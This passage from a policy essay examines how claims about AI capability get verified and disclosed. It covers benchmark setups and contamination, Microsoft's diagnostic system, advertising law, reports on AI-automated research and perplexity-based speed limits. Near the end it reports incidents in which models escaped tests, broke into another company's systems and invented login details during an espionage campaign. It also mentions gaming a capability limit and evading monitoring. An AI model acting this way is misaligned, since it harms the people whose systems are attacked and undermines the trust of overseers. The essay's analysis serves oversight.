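Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files passed Lean's checker. A second, independently written checker accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. He published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks.

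The volunteers could work this fast because they had agreed on the standard beforehand. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the four questions behind these checks eight days before the proof appeared. If a developer announced that "our model can do a junior accountant's job," there would be no such standard for checking the claim. Lawmakers who wanted quick checks of claims like that would have to pay somebody to write the tests in advance.

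The certificate confirms only part of the capability claim, because it covers the theorem and does not mention Claude. Torres cites a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. A proof checker would return the same result for a theorem whether the model had worked alone or a mathematician had stepped in to help it fifty times. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI also formulated its September solution of the Navier-Stokes problem in Lean, so the same limit applies there.

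The case also shows a problem with requiring checks before publication. Dozens of strangers could check the proof only because Alpöge had already released it. If a law had required him to wait for a certificate, he would have had to find a few trusted people with enough computing power and have them keep the proof secret, and the result would have been less convincing. A sensible rule would therefore let developers publish their evidence at any time and restrict only the advertising.

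### Two scores for one model

Most capability claims come with a score instead of a proof. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the test and keeps some of the games hidden. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it did so only with a special test setup. ARC Prize's result for the standard setup was 70.3% (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb," November 2026).

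The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown an even larger gap in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why. Under the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Who ran the adapted test |
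|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% | Strands Agents |

The last row comes from a Strands Agents post, *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands Agents makes a toolkit for building agents and was testing its own product, so its result deserves less trust than ARC Prize's figures. But it suggests that a buyer who compared Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.16% would learn more about the two setups than about the two models.

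Neither score is false. A customer whose software uses OpenAI's memory features would want the adapted score, and someone comparing models from several companies would want the standard one. OpenAI had argued for its own settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this older model had officially scored only 7.8% because the test setup discarded its reasoning after each move. ARC Prize replied that it used one setup for everyone to keep the comparison fair.

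The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score without naming the setup. ARC Prize published both scores the same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. An independent organisation had therefore finished its check by launch day, but a customer who read only the start of OpenAI's announcement still saw only one of the two scores. A verification rule would have to require developers to state the test conditions alongside the score. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one sentence would be enough: "100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, 70.3% with the standard setup, both run by ARC Prize."

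### How scores become inflated

Hidden questions matter because developers train models on so much text that it may include the test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured this by writing more than 1,000 new problems to match a popular set of school mathematics questions. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although that of the leading models of the time barely fell.

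Contamination can be much worse, and hard to detect. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang and colleagues deliberately trained a small model on reworded test questions, and it matched GPT-4, then the strongest model available, on several major benchmarks. The usual safeguard, searching the training data for strings of words copied from the test, missed the reworded questions.

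A developer can also inflate a score by choosing which results to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores 17 points apart. Several of them worked for Cohere, a competing developer, and the site's operators disputed parts of the paper.

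Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result by chance alone. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above that version's true level. If the company publishes only that score, readers will see an improvement that doesn't exist.

In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place ranking on LMArena for Llama 4 Maverick, but the ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena tightened its rules afterwards.

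Testers have since made contamination harder. ARC Prize reports top scores only on hidden tasks (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). It still cannot rule out leaks, because a commercial model runs on its developer's computers and the questions have to be sent there. ARC Prize therefore calls these tasks "semi-private", and it keeps a separate private set for competition entries that run offline. Some developers have also become more careful. OpenAI, for example, replaced the questions in ExploitBench, but the opening of its launch announcement still quotes Astra's 100% on that benchmark without mentioning the worry about contamination.

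Scores are still hard to interpret despite better secrecy. Changing the setup moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, several times the largest drop in the arithmetic study. Within the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. A developer could therefore mislead readers, even without contamination, by publishing only the score from its best combination of setup and reasoning level.

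### What changed for Microsoft's diagnostic system

On 30 June 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of very difficult cases, a rate more than four times that of experienced doctors. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, added that the company was still submitting the work for peer review. The reviewed paper appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, almost 16 months later.

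The system plays a doctor who starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. The original preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes turning 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises of this kind. A second model held each case file and revealed a finding only when the system asked for it. A third compared the final diagnosis with the published one. The 21 doctors in the study used the same interface.

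EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the later results, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 names the models that produced the best ones.

| | June 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases | 304 | 304 |
| Underlying model | OpenAI's o3 | Best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 |
| System's accuracy on difficult cases | 85.5% | 83% |
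| Doctors without references | 20% | 22% |
| Doctors with textbooks and online references | Not tested | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | Not tested | System 80%, doctors 47% |

The fall from 85.5% to 83% means little, because the underlying models had changed and the settings may have too. The doctors' results without references are nearly the same in both years, which suggests that the original comparison was sound for the conditions it tested. The new rows matter most because their conditions are closer to normal practice. The system's advantage fell from more than four times to 2.3 times against doctors who could look things up, and it was 1.7 times on more typical cases. The system still did much better than the doctors, but the "four times" figure had depended on unusually hard cases and on doctors working without references.

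Peer reviewers may not have prompted the extra tests, since Nori and colleagues had already listed both gaps as limitations in 2025. They had also noted that every patient in the 304 cases was seriously ill, so nobody could tell how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person. They had reasonably banned references to stop doctors from finding the published answers online.

A checker with the preprint could have found one problem in the 2025 announcement in an afternoon, without a new experiment. King and Nori wrote that the system was more accurate than doctors and had lower testing costs. In the preprint, the version that scored 85.5% cost $7,184 per case in tests and visits, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. A different version cost $2,396 and scored 79.9%. Both versions were impressive, but the most accurate one cost about 2.4 times as much as the doctors.

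Press coverage repeated the headline figure. Fortune published *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (Mikhail, 2025) three days after the announcement. Readers could tell from the word "claims" in the title that the result was Microsoft's own, but not that the doctors had worked without references. Coverage in 2026 again omitted conditions. EconoTimes reported that a cheaper version cost less than half as much as comparison systems, while IT之家 reported that the system cost half or a third as much as doctors.

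Peer reviewers seldom rerun a study, so publication in *Science* is weaker evidence than outside replication. To replicate the result, researchers at another hospital would test MAI-DxO on their own patients' cases. This would have been difficult in 2025, when Microsoft had released neither the system nor the benchmark. According to *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), the company has now agreed to give researchers its evaluation code and its method of estimating costs. It also plans a study with a Boston hospital involving real patients. New cases would help, because GPT-5.5 is recent enough that its training data could include discussions of the old ones.

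Nobody has yet compared the system with the specialists who normally handle such difficult cases or shown that it improves patients' health. A claim on either point would still be unverified after 16 months of checking.

### What only the developer's records show

Auditing a developer's records is the weakest of the four methods, because the developer produced them and could leave some out. But it can uncover facts that the stronger methods cannot. Rerunning the winning version would not reveal the 26 private versions that lost, and a machine-checked proof does not show how much help the model had.

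An auditor could check a claim about OpenAI's 377 mathematical results by reading the logs for a small sample of them. Suppose the company claimed that all of the results came from a single prompt, when in fact people had guided the model through a fifth of them. If the logs were complete, an auditor who read them for 30 results chosen at random would have only about a 0.1% chance of missing every guided one (0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.0012).

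An audit works best alongside another method, such as having an outsider rerun the test. The auditor can then find out how many earlier attempts the developer made and whether it dropped any questions from the total. Without the audit, a developer could have its best result verified and not disclose the others.

### Advertising law already requires proof first

American law already has a general version of the verification-first rule. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company that advertises an untested product breaks this rule even if the product later turns out to work. Securities law, by contrast, punishes false claims about AI but not untested claims that turn out to be true.

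How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the type of product and claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and what experts in the field consider adequate. These factors are similar to the quantities in the evidence-threshold arithmetic. A claim about diagnosing cancer would need much more support than a claim about drafting birthday greetings. If an advertisement claims a particular kind of proof, such as "clinical trials show", the company must have at least that proof.

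The FTC has applied the rule to AI. In 2024 DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which said its software could recognise AI-written text with 98% accuracy. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general writing, barely better than chance. The FTC alleged that the tool's model was trained only on academic text. The problem was again one of conditions, because Workado advertised a score for one kind of writing as if it applied to all kinds.

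The rule has two weaknesses as a model for frontier developers. First, the company judges its own evidence, and no outsider sees it unless the FTC investigates, perhaps years later. Second, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed one of the agency's main ways of recovering customers' money. A legislature could fix both without a new principle by requiring frontier developers to file their evidence when they make a major claim, and by fining them for claims made without any.

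### Free speech and prior approval

Requiring developers to get official approval before publishing would raise a constitutional problem in the United States. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before someone speaks. Mathematical proofs and research papers are fully protected speech, so courts would almost certainly strike down a law that stopped Alpöge from releasing his code until officials approved it.

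Advertising has less legal protection than most other speech. Under *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the government may ban misleading advertisements, but it needs a substantial reason to restrict truthful ones and may not restrict them more than necessary. A verification rule would delay true claims as well as false ones until they were checked, so judges would ask whether a less restrictive rule would be enough.

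The Food and Drug Administration refused to approve four health claims for dietary supplements because it found the evidence for them inconclusive. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the agency had to consider whether a disclaimer would prevent deception before it banned the claims. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), the same court reviewed a Federal Trade Commission order against a company that had advertised pomegranate juice as a remedy for disease. It allowed the commission to require one clinical trial before the company made such claims again, but rejected a blanket requirement of two.

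These decisions favour requiring developers to hold evidence for their claims and to describe it. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that the government may require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information that prevents deception. The conditions of a benchmark test seem to fit that description. Other countries have more freedom to require approval, but a developer's announcement reaches every country at once, so the American limits will matter elsewhere.

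### Delay, capture and rumours

Delaying a true claim harms customers, but the harm is easy to exaggerate. Microsoft's system was only a research demonstration in 2025, without approval for clinical use, so a delay in advertising it would not have kept it from any patient. Scientists would have lost more if Microsoft had withheld the preprint, which is another reason to exempt research papers from the delay. The objection to waiting is stronger for a cheap tool that people could use immediately, such as one that helps deaf people follow conversations, so the threshold should be lower and the check shorter for such tools.

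Verifiers can also become too close to the companies they check. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, got an early look at the model. A tester who depends on a developer for early access or money has a reason to be lenient. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

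ARC Prize's record is more encouraging. OpenAI criticised its setup in July, and by September ARC Prize had added the adapted one. It also kept the standard setup, published the unflattering 62.7% on launch day, and promised to label both from then on. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines each setup. The addition could look like giving in to a powerful company, but changing a test in response to fair criticism is less worrying when the old result stays visible.

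A rule could also stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this with factories in Gujarat, India, which normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them fixed fees from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Testing AI requires rarer skills than measuring pollution, so there may be few verifiers, but central payment would still help.

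If a developer has to keep quiet, some information will still leak. Employees talk, early testers post screenshots, and people with inside knowledge may trade shares. Complete silence would make rumours more valuable, so the developer should be free to confirm that a check is under way and to publish the evidence so that outsiders can begin their own checks. Around the time Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil shared another attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft by a human author, Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

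### Bans, labels and penalties

To avoid these difficulties, lawmakers could allow unverified claims but require a label. Whether that works better than banning them depends on how long verification takes and what the label contains.

Suppose developers make 100 claims a year, 80 true and 20 false. Each false claim does 20 units of harm if people believe it, and each month that people do not believe a true claim does 1 unit. If checking takes m months, banning publication until claims are checked does 80m units of harm, and having no rule does 20 × 20 = 400. If a bare "unverified" label makes readers half believe every claim, it halves the harm from false claims to 200 but adds 40m from doubt about true ones. The total, 200 + 40m, is always halfway between the harm from a ban and the harm from no rule, so one of those two is always at least as good as the label.

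A label is more useful if it leads readers to doubt false claims more than true ones. Suppose a label that gives the test setup, the number of attempts and the comparison group prevents 80% of the harm from false claims and casts doubt on only 10% of the true ones. The total loss is then 80 + 8m.

| Length of check | Ban until checked | "Unverified" label | Label with conditions | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
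| One day | 3 | 201 | 80 | 400 |
| Three months | 240 | 320 | 104 | 400 |
| 16 months | 1,280 | 840 | 208 | 400 |

The amounts are invented, and the last kind of label does well only if readers can use the information, which a hospital's purchasing committee probably could but a patient scrolling through headlines probably could not. Still, the pattern fits the three cases. The developer might as well wait for a check that takes a day, but when the check takes 16 months, a ban does more harm than the false claims it prevents would. In that case, the label "doctors worked without references" would have been more informative than "not yet peer reviewed".

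Labels don't stop a developer from lying in them, so the law also needs penalties. If a false benchmark score brings in $50 million of extra profit and the developer has a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $250 million to make lying unprofitable on average. The $193,000 that DoNotPay paid would not deter a frontier developer. If random audits raised the chance of detection to 80%, a fine of just over $62.5 million would be enough.

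## Capability gains that are also warnings

Waiting for an outside check makes sense when a capability claim only helps to sell a product, but it delays a warning when the capability is dangerous. Customers would pay for a model that finds software flaws better than human experts do, but criminals could use it to attack anyone whose software has flaws. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model "alarmed and excited many people", especially because of its hacking ability.

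Accounting offers little guidance on capability gains that are also warnings. When a borrower's factory becomes more valuable, the bank is safer, so accountants can wait for proof of the gain without putting the bank at risk. But a gain in an AI developer's capabilities can make outsiders less safe. A warning delayed almost 16 months for peer review, as Microsoft's diagnostic results were, would usually come too late to be useful.

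### Gains that developers already have to report

The EU already requires early notice of one kind of capability gain. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, or after it becomes known that the model will reach it. Suppose a training run performs 10²⁴ operations a day. It reaches the threshold on day 10, so the notice is due by day 24, or sooner if the developer knew from its plans that the run would reach the threshold. The notice may be due before anyone has tested what the model can do.

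The developer may argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to substantiate the argument, and the Commission can reject it. The rule therefore requires a warning based on a count of operations alone but requires evidence for any reassurance, as an asymmetric rule should when a gain is dangerous. Its weakness is that the count measures computing rather than ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing.

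Measure 7.5 of the EU's Code of Practice comes closer to covering capability itself. Developers must tell the AI Office about scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data or computing power) if these suggest new ways of making models more capable. They must also describe new architectures that greatly improve ability or efficiency. But this information goes into the model report, which is due when the model reaches the market. A developer that discovered a new scaling law in January and released a model based on it in September could keep the discovery from the AI Office for eight months.

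In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed an agreement to share information about software flaws, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the members had used the agreement. Other developers are well placed to understand a warning about such capabilities, and may have a similar model to check. But they are also the companies most likely to respond by racing to match the capability, and they can share the warning among themselves without having to tell the public or officials.

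A US executive order of June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine some models before release, under what it calls a voluntary framework. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that the government would get access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, down from 90. The same article quotes a description of Mythos as "a wake-up call for the wider industries beyond AI". An intelligence agency might also have mixed feelings about such a model, because it can find flaws in an adversary's power grids as well as in American ones.

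The administration has not published the test for deciding which models the order covers. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reports that the test was due on 1 August and that the White House later said it had finished on time but did not disclose the contents. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026) that the framework was based on "state-of-the-art" ability and national-security risk but did not clearly define either. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and a developer that wasn't there can't tell whether its new model qualifies, which undermines an early-notice rule. Rocco, in *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret*, quotes the head of an advocacy group, who similarly objects that a rulebook restrains companies only if outsiders know the rules.

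### When AI does more of the research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants AI developers to have a separate duty to report their use of AI in AI research. Investors could reasonably welcome a model that does more of its developer's research, because the company can improve its products faster. But giving the model more of that work could also leave people with less control over what the next model is like.

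In September 2026, Anthropic voluntarily published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it would be weak support for an advertisement, but the rise is steep enough to justify telling a regulator.

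ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would make such reports compulsory for companies that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The proposal borrows from securities law. Developers would file a confidential report every quarter and an extra one within four business days of discovering a material change. If a developer learned on Monday 8 February 2027 that the share of its computing power devoted to autonomous research had jumped from 10% to 35%, it would have to report the change by Friday 12 February. Under California's law, it could wait until its next quarterly summary.

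ARI would base the reports mainly on quantities an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that AI systems use for research without supervision and the share of their output that a person reviews. Developers' own estimates of how many researchers their models replace would only supplement these measures. Developers would also say whether supervisors have enough time and information to assess each automated step. A reviewer who receives 5,000 changes in an eight-hour day has less than six seconds for each, so a rule that only required human approval would provide little protection.

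Under the proposal, regulators could punish a developer for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. This would give companies less reason to hide bad news without making them immune for any harm they cause. ARI leaves important details of measurement to later rules, including how large a change must be to count as material. The Institute for Security and Technology has warned that metrics for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, do not yet exist. PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026) shows that ARI was still promoting the proposal in October.

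A study of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator, illustrates how hard this kind of news is to publish. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about double speed. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

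Brinsa complains that the public got "the verdict without the evidence". But the agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, which is much better than silent editing. A finding that research is accelerating is useful even with thin published evidence because it calls for more caution, but a reassuring finding is not a reason to relax if readers cannot see the evidence for it.

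### What a speed limit would measure

By late 2026, the leaders of two frontier developers were proposing limits that depend on knowing how capable the newest models are. "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.

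Neither proposal could work if developers reported a model's ability only at release, because by then the model may already have spent three months helping to build its successor. A 90-day check before reporting would use up Amodei's longest waiting period. Developers would therefore have to report provisional figures for unreleased models, whose scores they have had the least time to verify.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

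log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, and at 60% it would have 0.51. Researchers also call this figure the pretraining loss, because it measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers commit to not crossing agreed limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. This warning is unusually early because he is asking for precautions against abilities that nobody has yet observed.

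OpenAI also published its own figures, which include an internal model beyond GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on. The small sample would be a reason to delay an advertisement, but it is a poor reason to delay a warning that progress may be speeding up.

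Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese technology report on the reply, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), lists the drawbacks.

Loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first.

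Developers could also avoid the limit by making the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on the first stage would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic says it has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could use the time they gained to look for better ways to train.

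Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures fit the dangers better, though Anthropic also gains something from them. A company that thinks its strength lies in reinforcement learning has a reason to dislike a limit on pretraining, and an opposite reason to dislike a limit on overall ability. Whatever the motive, the published scores support the objection about missing progress.

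Comparing companies is harder still. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict text equally well, with a total loss of 0.96 per word. A model that uses 1.2 tokens per word has a loss of 0.80 per token, and one that uses 1.6 has 0.60. If companies had to stop when loss fell below 0.70 per token, only the second company would have to stop. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this difference.

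Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could build such a shared test fairly easily. They worry more about cheating. A developer could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z, and its perplexity would then be infinite on any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones without reading the training code and trying to draw out hidden abilities. They still support the limit as a start, because it would slow development and the developers could improve the standard later.

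Developers usually want to publish the highest score they can get because it helps sell the model, but a speed limit gives them a reason to report the lowest, since a high score might stop development. A claim that a model is still under the limit is therefore a reassuring claim and needs strong proof. Regulators could use these conflicting incentives by forbidding developers to advertise any result they had not already reported under the limit, which would make it harder to report weak results to officials while advertising strong ones to customers.

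### Incident reports that advertise

Some bad news also helps sell a product. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' intrusions in July 2026, some readers suspected marketing. A model that can find an unknown flaw, escape from a test and break into another company must be very capable, and technology reporters publicized the story for free. harmoniousdiscourse largely agrees with this criticism. It also repeats a researcher's complaint that talk of models "going rogue" obscures a familiar problem, in which a system pursues the literal goal it was given by whatever means it can find.

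The newsletter's better argument is that if disclosure is optional, companies can publish the failures that make their models look powerful and withhold the ones that make their staff look careless. The public record would then exaggerate what AI can do and understate ordinary negligence.

The evidence from 2026 fits this only partly, because much of what the two companies disclosed was unflattering. OpenAI admitted missing early warning signs, Anthropic's intrusions relied on weak passwords and unprotected pages, and the false murder tip did not show impressive capability. But Anthropic disclosed the tip under close public attention, so that disclosure does not show what companies would choose to reveal when the public is paying less attention.

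Anthropic had faced similar suspicion in November 2025, when it reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude Code tool in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The hackers succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic said AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the work, and people had stepped in at only a few points. It also said Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

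Security researchers complained that they could check little in the report because it lacked the technical traces these reports usually include, such as network addresses and malicious files, which would let other organisations look for the same intruders. It also gave no evidence for blaming China. Some researchers, quoted by Ars Technica at the time, doubted that attackers could get so much unsupervised work from a model when ordinary users could not. Anthropic also had to correct its claim that the attack made thousands of requests per second to say that it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

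Sceptics could read the 80% to 90% figure as a boast about Claude. To protect themselves, defenders needed to know that attackers were using AI agents this way and how to recognise the intrusion, but they didn't need the figure. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and says it notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities while investigating. It could have delayed publishing the figure until an outsider had read the logs and explained how to count "work", since counting keystrokes, hours or decisions could give very different percentages.

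### Sorting a statement by its effect

In each of these cases, calling the news good or bad does not settle when it should come out. The costs that set the evidence threshold depend on what people do in response, so the way to sort a statement is to ask what a reader who believed it would do:

- A statement that calls for more caution should go out early, on weak evidence.
- A statement that permits less caution, or helps sell the product or the company's shares, should wait for proof.
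- If it does both, the developer should separate the warning from the selling point and send the warning first.

A capability gain creates a further complication that an ordinary fault does not, because the announcement can do harm even when it is true. Rivals may speed up to match the new ability, and criminals may try to get hold of the model. Call that harm R, and suppose it occurs whether or not the suspected danger turns out to be real. With F as the cost of a false alarm and M as the cost of a missed danger, the expected cost of announcing is (1 − p) × F + R, and the expected cost of silence is p × M. Announcing is better when

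p > (F + R)/(F + M).

With F = 1 and M = 20, a confidential notice that reaches no rivals has R = 0 and the familiar threshold of about 5%. If a public announcement adds 10 units of harm through racing, its threshold rises to 11/21, or about 52%. If it adds more than 20, the threshold exceeds 100%, so the developer should never make the announcement, however sure it is. This would apply to a detailed recipe for a dangerous weapon, but seldom to a statement that a danger exists.

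The developer therefore sends the regulator a prompt confidential notice, warns the public once the evidence is stronger, and advertises the capability only after it has been verified. Suppose that on Monday 5 April 2027 an unreleased model breaks into nine of ten well-protected test systems. The developer suspects that the flaws were in the model's training data and gives the result a 40% chance of being real. That is enough to notify the regulator but not to warn the public. New tests raise the chance to 70% by 16 April, when the developer announces that it has restricted a model because of its hacking ability. Outside testers finish on 26 April, the chance reaches 97%, and the developer may advertise the result.

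Here is how the test would sort that case and three others:

| Case | What goes out early | What waits for proof |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model shows new hacking ability | A confidential notice to the regulator and to makers of the software at risk | Scores and comparisons with human experts |
| AI takes over more of a developer's research | A confidential filing on the change and on how much people still review | Claims to investors that products will improve faster |
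| A model approaches an agreed speed limit | Any credible result that puts it near or over the limit | The claim that it is still under the limit |
| Spies use a model in a hacking campaign | A warning to victims, with traces that other defenders can look for | The share of the work that AI did |

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August does fairly well by this test because the company issued the warning well before it had proof, although it skipped the confidential stage and told everyone at once. A split release would have given rivals less notice, but the public might have had to wait until 1 September. Whether that delay would have been worthwhile depends on R, which nobody has measured. Astra's first 100% score on ExploitBench was reason for concern, but it wasn't strong enough evidence for a public capability claim because contamination was still possible.

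In the research case, investors complicate the timing. Once a developer's shares trade publicly, a large capability gain may be material, and securities law limits how the company can discuss it with selected investors. A confidential report to a safety regulator need not conflict with those limits, but its recipients could profit by trading before the public knows. The regulator's staff would need the same trading restrictions that already apply to officials with access to other market-moving information.

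A speed limit is hardest to apply when the measured figure is close to it. If a developer measures a log-perplexity of 0.71, with a possible error of 0.02 either way, it cannot show that the true figure is above a limit of 0.70. It should treat the limit as reached until better measurement shows otherwise. Developers will rightly object that they would have to stop early because of a noisy test, but they are also best able to pay for a larger test that reduces the error.

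The espionage case requires splitting a single document sentence by sentence. This should be manageable, because security companies already share technical traces with defenders separately from the reports they give to journalists. Some facts will still belong in both. If AI did most of the work, defenders should prepare for more frequent attacks, so Anthropic could fairly have warned them early that the agent seemed to need little supervision, without giving a precise percentage for the AI's share of the work.

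### False alarms, races, leaks and hype

Regulators can tolerate the false alarms from a low threshold if their first response is a phone call. False alarms are harder on the makers of the affected software, whose engineers may work nights on a flaw that the model never found. The developer should therefore tell them what it has observed, such as a crash in a particular part of a browser, and how sure it is that the model can exploit the crash.

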